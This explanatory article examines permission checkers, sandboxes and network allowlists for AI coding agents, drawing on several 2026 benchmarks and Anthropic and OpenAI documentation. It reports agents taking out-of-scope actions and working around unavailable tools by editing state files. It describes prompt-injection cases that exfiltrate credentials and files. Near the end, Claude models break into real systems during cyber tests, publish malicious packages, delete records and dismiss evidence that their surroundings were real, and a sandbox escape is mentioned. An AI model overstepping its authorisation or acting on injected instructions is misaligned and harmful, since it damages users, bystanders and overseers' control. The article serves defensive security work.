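Independent researchers have found much higher miss rates on a different kind of task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to cancel jobs, restart services, delete old files produced by experiments, or remove branches. Each request makes the user's goal clear but leaves out something important, such as exactly which items the agent may touch.

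Claude Code's agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81% of those that went beyond what the user had authorised. More than a third of the 253 actions bypassed the checker because they were edits to files inside the project. Of the 160 actions it reviewed, the checker allowed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

The gap in coverage mattered most when the agent was deleting old experiment files, where auto mode missed 92.9%. The usual command-line tool was sometimes unavailable in the test, so agents got the same effect by editing files that recorded the system's state. This may be less common where the normal tools work, but it shows that the tiers depend on the assumption that dangerous actions will be commands rather than file edits.

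Agents often guess when a request is vague. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on tasks based on documented incidents and known software behaviour, varying only how clearly the request described each task. Between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary. The quality of the agents' actions fell most when the target was unclear, and the agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would have wide effects.

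### The November study of three checkers

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used AmPermBench to test the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. They set Codex to seek approval for commands that changed things inside its sandbox. Many of these commands would normally run without review. A program labelled an action out of scope if the action affected anything the benchmark's answer key did not permit.

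In the original runs, Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%), and Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%). Each checker judged its own agent's actions, so these rates are not a fair ranking. The Codex and Qwen Code checkers also blocked a slightly larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones. The researchers found no statistically significant evidence that any of the three checkers distinguished authorised actions from out-of-scope ones.

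The likely reason is that the checkers lacked the information they needed. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets (numbered work items). The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request does not mention ownership. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any earlier tool output.

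Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the agent's limits, such as whose files it could delete. They asked the checkers to judge the same recorded actions again.

| | Missed, original request | Missed, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
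| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Making a checker stricter normally reduces misses but increases false blocks. Here both fell, although the drop in Codex's false blocks was too small to rule out chance. Claude Code's figures for the original requests differ from those in the first run because the researchers ran its checker again and its decisions varied. In three rounds, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

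Using a more capable checker model did not solve the problem. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's rose from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 legitimate actions, Claude Code wrongly blocked 134, up from 23.

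Giving the checkers more information about the items did not help either when the limits were missing. Yang and colleagues ran nine models through the same checking procedure. The overall miss rate was 58% with the usual information and 62% when the models also saw tool outputs. Information that a file belongs to a colleague is of little use to a checker that hasn't been told the user meant only their own files.

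Once the request stated the limits, adding tool outputs cut misses from 9% to 2%. The effect was largest when an agent cancelled a job by its number. The command did not include the job's owner, so a checker that could not see the earlier list of jobs missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations, compared with 4% when it could see the list. This is a measurable drawback of hiding tool outputs from the checker, as Claude Code and Qwen Code do. The tool outputs in the study contained no malicious text, so the results cannot show whether the gain would justify the greater exposure to prompt injection.

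Codex's remaining misses had a different cause. Its checker rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one round with the limits stated, it rated authorisation as low for 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions. It blocked all 46 of those that it rated high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually because the effect seemed small or reversible. Approving medium-risk actions may be sensible when the user's wishes are uncertain, but the checker had already identified these actions as unauthorised.

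### Why the results do not contradict each other

Miss rates of 17% and 81% for the same product can both be accurate, because the tests contain different actions. Somebody had noticed and objected to each of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, and many attacks in the other tests involved sending secrets to a stranger, which hardly any user would want. A checker can recognise these without knowing much about the user's plans. In AmPermBench, deleting an old file is often what the user asked for, and when a deletion is wrong, it is only because the file belongs to someone else. Ji and colleagues also attribute the difference to the workload.

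A checker also cannot enforce a limit that nobody has given it. If a user asks an assistant to delete all old files in a range, even a careful human might delete a colleague's files too. It would be a little unfair to blame a checker for approving this, but the colleague would still lose the files. The user knows whose files they meant, so they can prevent this better than any checker if the approval prompt shows who owns the files and they read it.

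However, the missing limits only partly explain the mistakes of Claude Code's checker. Under its instructions, whatever the agent chose for itself is unauthorised, and Anthropic's examples include blocking an agent that guessed which job a user meant. Applying this rule strictly would have stopped many of the guesses in AmPermBench, but it would probably also have blocked more legitimate work, since an agent has to fill in some details of almost any request.

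Anthropic's analysis of its misses and the November study therefore both indicate that the checkers' main difficulty is working out what the user has agreed to. None of these tests measures how often real requests are as vague as those in AmPermBench, so the miss rate in everyday use could be very different from both 17% and 81%.

### Stating the limits in advance

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran all 128 tasks on each product with the limits in the request, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

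Real users would probably see a smaller benefit. The researchers wrote the statements from the benchmark's answer key, so they contained every limit that mattered. A person writing a request may not know that the folder contains a colleague's files, or may not think to mention it. Yang and colleagues did not test incomplete or mistaken statements. They suggest that the agent should ask when it is unsure of the limits, but they did not measure how often it would ask. Too many questions could bring back the fatigue that auto mode was meant to relieve.

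Users can put lasting limits in Claude Code's file of standing instructions, which the checker reads. They can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish anything until they have reviewed it. The checker should then block matching actions until the user lifts the limit, even if the agent decides that the condition has been met. But the checker finds these limits by rereading the conversation, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove them. Yue says compaction made OpenClaw lose her instruction to wait.

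Anthropic tells users who want a firm guarantee to write a deny-rule. That works for a command the agent should never run. A deny-rule against deleting other people's files is much harder to write, because the command often includes the file's name but not its owner's.

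## How far does isolation limit the damage?

A permission checker has to work out what the user wanted, and it often fails when the request is unclear. Isolation puts the agent inside a boundary that the operating system, a virtual machine or a network filter enforces, whatever the model decides to do. Enforcing that boundary doesn't require working out what the user wanted.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal security exercise from February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions, and the employee ran it in Claude Code. One step was to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, a safeguard that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would have found no mismatch. A sandbox that hid the credentials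 file or blocked the connection would have prevented the theft even if the attack went undetected. All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the result does not measure how often such tricks work in general.

### What each layer stops

The simplest layer of isolation is a separate user account for the agent. The operating system can then keep the agent out of the owner's private files, including browser profiles and saved keys. A separate account does not restrict internet access, and the agent may still reach a browser's debugging port or another agent's gateway on the loopback address. The owner also has to give the new account access to whatever the agent is working on.

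A file-system sandbox limits which files a program can read or change, even when the program runs under the user's own account. Claude Code's sandbox uses Seatbelt, which is part of macOS, and a tool called bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic, every program that a command starts inherits the same limits, so a Python script cannot get around them, though it can get around a rule that checks only a command's text. But the sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set moments) still run directly on the user's machine.

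A container can hold the whole agent, including its tools. The container normally has its own loopback address, so the agent cannot reach services on the host machine unless someone opens a route. Claude runs code for the claude.ai chat service in a container on Anthropic's servers, and the files last only for that session. The agent can do little damage there, but it also cannot work on the user's own files.

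Ordinary containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let a program escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder, but it takes longer to start. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can access only a folder the user has chosen and Claude's own settings folder. Anthropic chose this stronger boundary because office workers are less likely than programmers to be able to tell whether a shell command is safe. The agent can still damage files in the chosen folder. One setting prevents it from deleting files but allows it to edit them, so it could still ruin their contents.

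A network allowlist lists the sites that programs in the sandbox may contact. In Claude Code, a proxy outside the sandbox checks each connection against the list. The proxy checks only the site's name and does not decrypt the traffic, so it cannot inspect what the agent sends to a permitted site.

Credentials made for one task limit what an agent can do in the services it reaches. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the user's GitHub credentials stay outside the sandbox, and the agent gets a substitute that works only with a proxy. The proxy checks, for example, that the agent is pushing to the right branch, and then adds the real credential. A misled agent could still push bad code to that branch, but it could not steal the GitHub token. Narrow token scopes and separate browser profiles similarly limit the damage.

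### Following one hostile file

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, but a file in the project contains hidden instructions to collect secrets and send them to a stranger, and the model follows them. In the table below, the file limits confine reading and writing to the project folder, and the network limits allow access to only a few listed sites.

| What the agent could do | No isolation | File limits only | File and network limits |
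|---|---|---|---|
| Read keys elsewhere in the user's account | Yes | No | No |
| Change files outside the project | Yes | No | No |
| Send the project's code to the stranger | Yes | Yes | Only through a listed site |
| Download a harmful program | Yes | Yes, but it runs under the file limits | Only from a listed site |
| Damage or alter the project | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Limiting only file access protects the rest of the computer, but the agent can still send out everything in the project, including any passwords left there. Limiting only network access would also be weak, because an agent with free access to files could easily escape the sandbox and regain network access, according to *Beyond permission prompts*, Anthropic's October 2025 announcement of Claude Code's sandbox.

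Many sandboxes have weaker file limits than those in this example. By default, Claude Code's sandbox restricts writing to the project but lets commands read files elsewhere. A misled agent could therefore read the user's keys, and only the network limits would keep it from sending them out. Users can prevent this by blocking access to sensitive files. OpenAI says Codex users can make particular files unreadable while still letting the agent edit the project.

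The last row of the table applies to any agent that has to change code. If the agent adds harmful code to the project and the programmer later runs the project outside the sandbox, that code runs with the programmer's privileges. Isolation only delays this danger unless someone finds the harmful code in review first.

### Sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic introduced its sandbox partly to reduce approval fatigue. Claude Code can run commands inside the sandbox without asking the user, and prompts only when a command needs something outside it, such as access to a new website. Anthropic reported that this cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. That figure does not measure how much harm the sandbox prevented, and Anthropic's own programmers may not be typical users.

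Codex's sandbox is on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it usually limits the agent to the current project and starts with network access off. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles. One lets commands read but not write, another also lets them write in the project and in temporary folders, and the third removes the sandbox's restrictions. Users can turn on internet access for commands and list which domains to allow or block. OpenAI says these rules also cover any programs that the commands start. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

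### A permitted site can still leak data

A sandboxed agent can still leak files through the network connections it is allowed to use. Outside researchers found such a flaw in Claude Cowork, whose virtual machine allowed traffic to Anthropic's servers because the product needs it to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. Anthropic had written in its October 2025 announcement that sandboxing keeps even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", which this flaw showed was too strong.

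The network filter checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token. It now advises treating each entry on an allowlist as permission to use every function at that address. Even a short allowlist can let data out if one of the sites accepts uploads from anyone.

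Anthropic observes that the widely used virtual machine and container software in its products held up, while the filter it wrote itself failed. This favors using established tools, though someone still has to write the rules for them.

### The pull towards more access

A new tool may need a file, a program or a website that the sandbox blocks. The first version of Cowork ran local MCP servers inside the virtual machine, where updates to the virtual machine could break them, and some needed a database or another program on the host. Anthropic moved the servers to the host and now treats them like any other software the user has chosen to install. This made the tools work, but a misled agent can now act outside the virtual machine by calling a server on the host.

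Anthropic also moved the agent loop out of Cowork's virtual machine because the product stopped working whenever the machine failed to start. The company says this had little effect on security, since the code the agent writes still runs inside the virtual machine.

Users face the same temptation with individual commands. Anthropic describes a Claude Code setting that determines whether a command that fails in the sandbox can run outside it. Such an exception is often reasonable, but it again leaves the decision to a person or a permission checker, with the weaknesses of either.

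Isolation can also interfere with other security tools. The monitoring software that many companies run on employees' computers cannot track activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs of that activity, but concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### How much work do the limits prevent?

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how such restrictions affect agents' performance. It tested 12 combinations of model and harness, including Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.5 in Grok Build. Each combination attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work, three times under each of three policies. The first policy gave the agent administrator rights and open internet access. The second ran it as an ordinary user. The third and strictest also limited the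 agent to 205 domains, plus the one its harness needed, and made most of the file system read-only.

All 12 combinations completed fewer tasks and cost more under the strictest policy. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 percentage points, and its cost per task rose by 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by only 7.1 points, but its cost per task rose by 167%. Some of the drop in success rates was unavoidable because seven tasks required something the policy prohibited.

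On the other 82 tasks, the average success rate was 72.5% with no restrictions, 66.9% when agents ran as an ordinary user without administrator rights, and 65.1% under the strictest policy. Removing administrator rights accounted for about three-quarters of the drop, and the further limits on files, network access and privileges accounted for the rest, less than two points. On 32 tasks where the benchmark's own solution no longer worked under the strictest policy, running the agents cost 1.75 times as much as usual without administrator rights and 2.59 times as much under the strictest policy.

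The agents discovered the restrictions only when an action failed, and they rarely gave up early. Many of the extra failures were runs that timed out, and runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refused connections. Telling an agent at the start which sites it can reach might avoid some of this waste, but Davidovich and colleagues did not test that. They also did not include any attacks, so their results measure how much the restrictions hindered the agents' work but not how much protection the restrictions provided.

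Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. They tested six harnesses (Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot), all running the model GLM-5.2, on 23 coding tasks. They planted malicious material in places such as project files, tool descriptions and outside services. Software checked how much of the user's task the agent had completed and how many of the attacker's aims it had carried out. The table shows some of the settings they turned off and on.

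| Setting | Attack checks that succeeded, off | On | Task checks passed, off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |
| Limits on MCP tools | 82.2% | 54.2% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |

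Each setting had its own tasks and attacks, so the rows should not be read as a ranking. The attacks in the network tests worked by sending data out, which network isolation prevents. Similarly, a list of blocked commands does well against attacks that use those commands, but may do much worse against others.

Network isolation hardly affected work that the agent could do locally. Of the 162 additional task checks that failed, 161 required a network connection. In one task, the agent had to install a software package from an online registry, but the installation also sent data to the attacker. Cutting off the network prevented both the installation and the leak. Allowing connections only to the registry might have let the agent finish the task without leaking data, but the harmful package would still have run inside the sandbox.

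The effect of limits on file locations varied widely between products, which the average does not show. These limits cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero in Codex and from 90% to zero in gptme, but the rate stayed at 97.5% in Claude Code and barely changed in Qwen Code. Codex used its operating-system sandbox, while Claude Code's file rules do not cover everything a script does. This may explain the difference between the two, since the attacks used helper programs to change files outside the permitted folders.

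Attack success also depended on approvals. It was 29.2% when a second model reviewed requests and 95.6% when Zhu and colleagues had harnesses approve every action automatically. Someone who turns off approvals relies heavily on isolation, which may not be on. In a wider survey, the researchers checked 40 harnesses for ten security mechanisms. They confirmed 205 cases in which a harness had one of the mechanisms, and in 109 of these the user had to turn it on. Those 109 include automatic approval, which most products sensibly leave off.

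### Limits within a web page

A network allowlist can restrict an agent to a shopping site, but it cannot separate the shop's buttons from a stranger's review on the same page. Researchers have therefore tried to isolate parts of a page from each other.

*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that sits between the agent and the browser. For each button, link or form field, a model decides whether the user's task requires it. The model receives only the task, the item's own text and the parts of the page that enclose it, so a malicious review elsewhere on the page cannot influence the decision. A second process works inwards from the outermost part of the page, looking for signs, such as a "Reviews" heading, that what follows comes from users or advertisers. It can then remove that content or let the agent read it without clicking on anything there. Ordinary software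 enforces these restrictions and rejects any action on an item that is off limits.

This design depends on how web pages are structured. In a sample of 90,408 pieces of untrusted content from real pages, Villa and colleagues found that only 1.2% enclosed something an agent could click or fill in. In about 0.1%, there was also no earlier sign that the content was untrusted, which left the labelling model exposed to it.

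Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on WebArena, a set of realistic copies of websites, with GPT-5.4-mini as the agent. Across three kinds of malicious pop-up, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 26.6% of its tasks with Prismata and 29.9% without it, a relative drop of about one ninth. In a smaller set of 20 tasks, Prismata raised model costs from $1.11 to $1.62, even with the savings from reusing earlier decisions about similar pages.

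Prismata's results against pop-ups are promising, but it cannot help when an attack stays within the task. If the user asks for the best-reviewed product, the agent has to read reviews, and fake ones can still mislead it. Prismata also works only with text, so it does not cover instructions hidden in images. It enforces its boundaries firmly, but those boundaries depend on labels assigned by models, and a labeling mistake could leave a dangerous button available.

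*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) instead lets the user decide what the agent may see or use. Each permission combines a resource with an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. The same permission applies whether the agent uses a calendar's programming interface or its website. On the website, the system hides anything the agent has no permission to see or use.

Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with agents that ran GPT-5.4-mini and used Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read June's calendar could not read July's or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user allowed that booking, and it needed another permission to read the credit card details. The researchers demonstrated only chosen cases and did not measure how often attacks succeed or how many ordinary tasks the system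 disrupts.

The main practical difficulty is that someone has to describe which parts of each website correspond to which permissions, and update the description when the site changes. Parts of a page that the description does not mention stay visible, so an outdated description could expose private data. Permissions also last until the user removes them, so an agent given permission to change one appointment could later use it to delete another on the same day.

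### When the boundary is missing

An isolated environment protects outsiders only if someone has set it up correctly. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environments, which an outside partner had built, were connected to the internet. Anthropic had earlier attributed the connection to a misunderstanding with the partner.

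Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and the model then entered a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products.

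Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That is very likely, since every victim was on the internet. But the company also blames the models, whose behaviour it calls misaligned. They tended to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, and they took harmful actions to finish the task.

The error was also hard to notice. One incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 test records missed it, and the company did not find it until August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Even a correctly configured sandbox may contain a flaw. According to the same post, OpenAI's models escaped a sealed sandbox during an evaluation.

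Mistakes in setup can affect ordinary users too. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, so a malicious project could run code before the user answered. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the answer before loading the settings.

For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation, keep access keys outside the environment and monitor the model as it works. It also wants the model to be instructed in the prompt not to use the internet, rather than told that there is none. If the setup is wrong and the model can reach the internet, the instruction still applies, but a model told that there is no internet has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

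Software can carry out some of these checks. Before each run in their benchmark, Davidovich and colleagues had a program attempt actions that the policy should block and others that it should allow. If a required check failed, the agent did not start.
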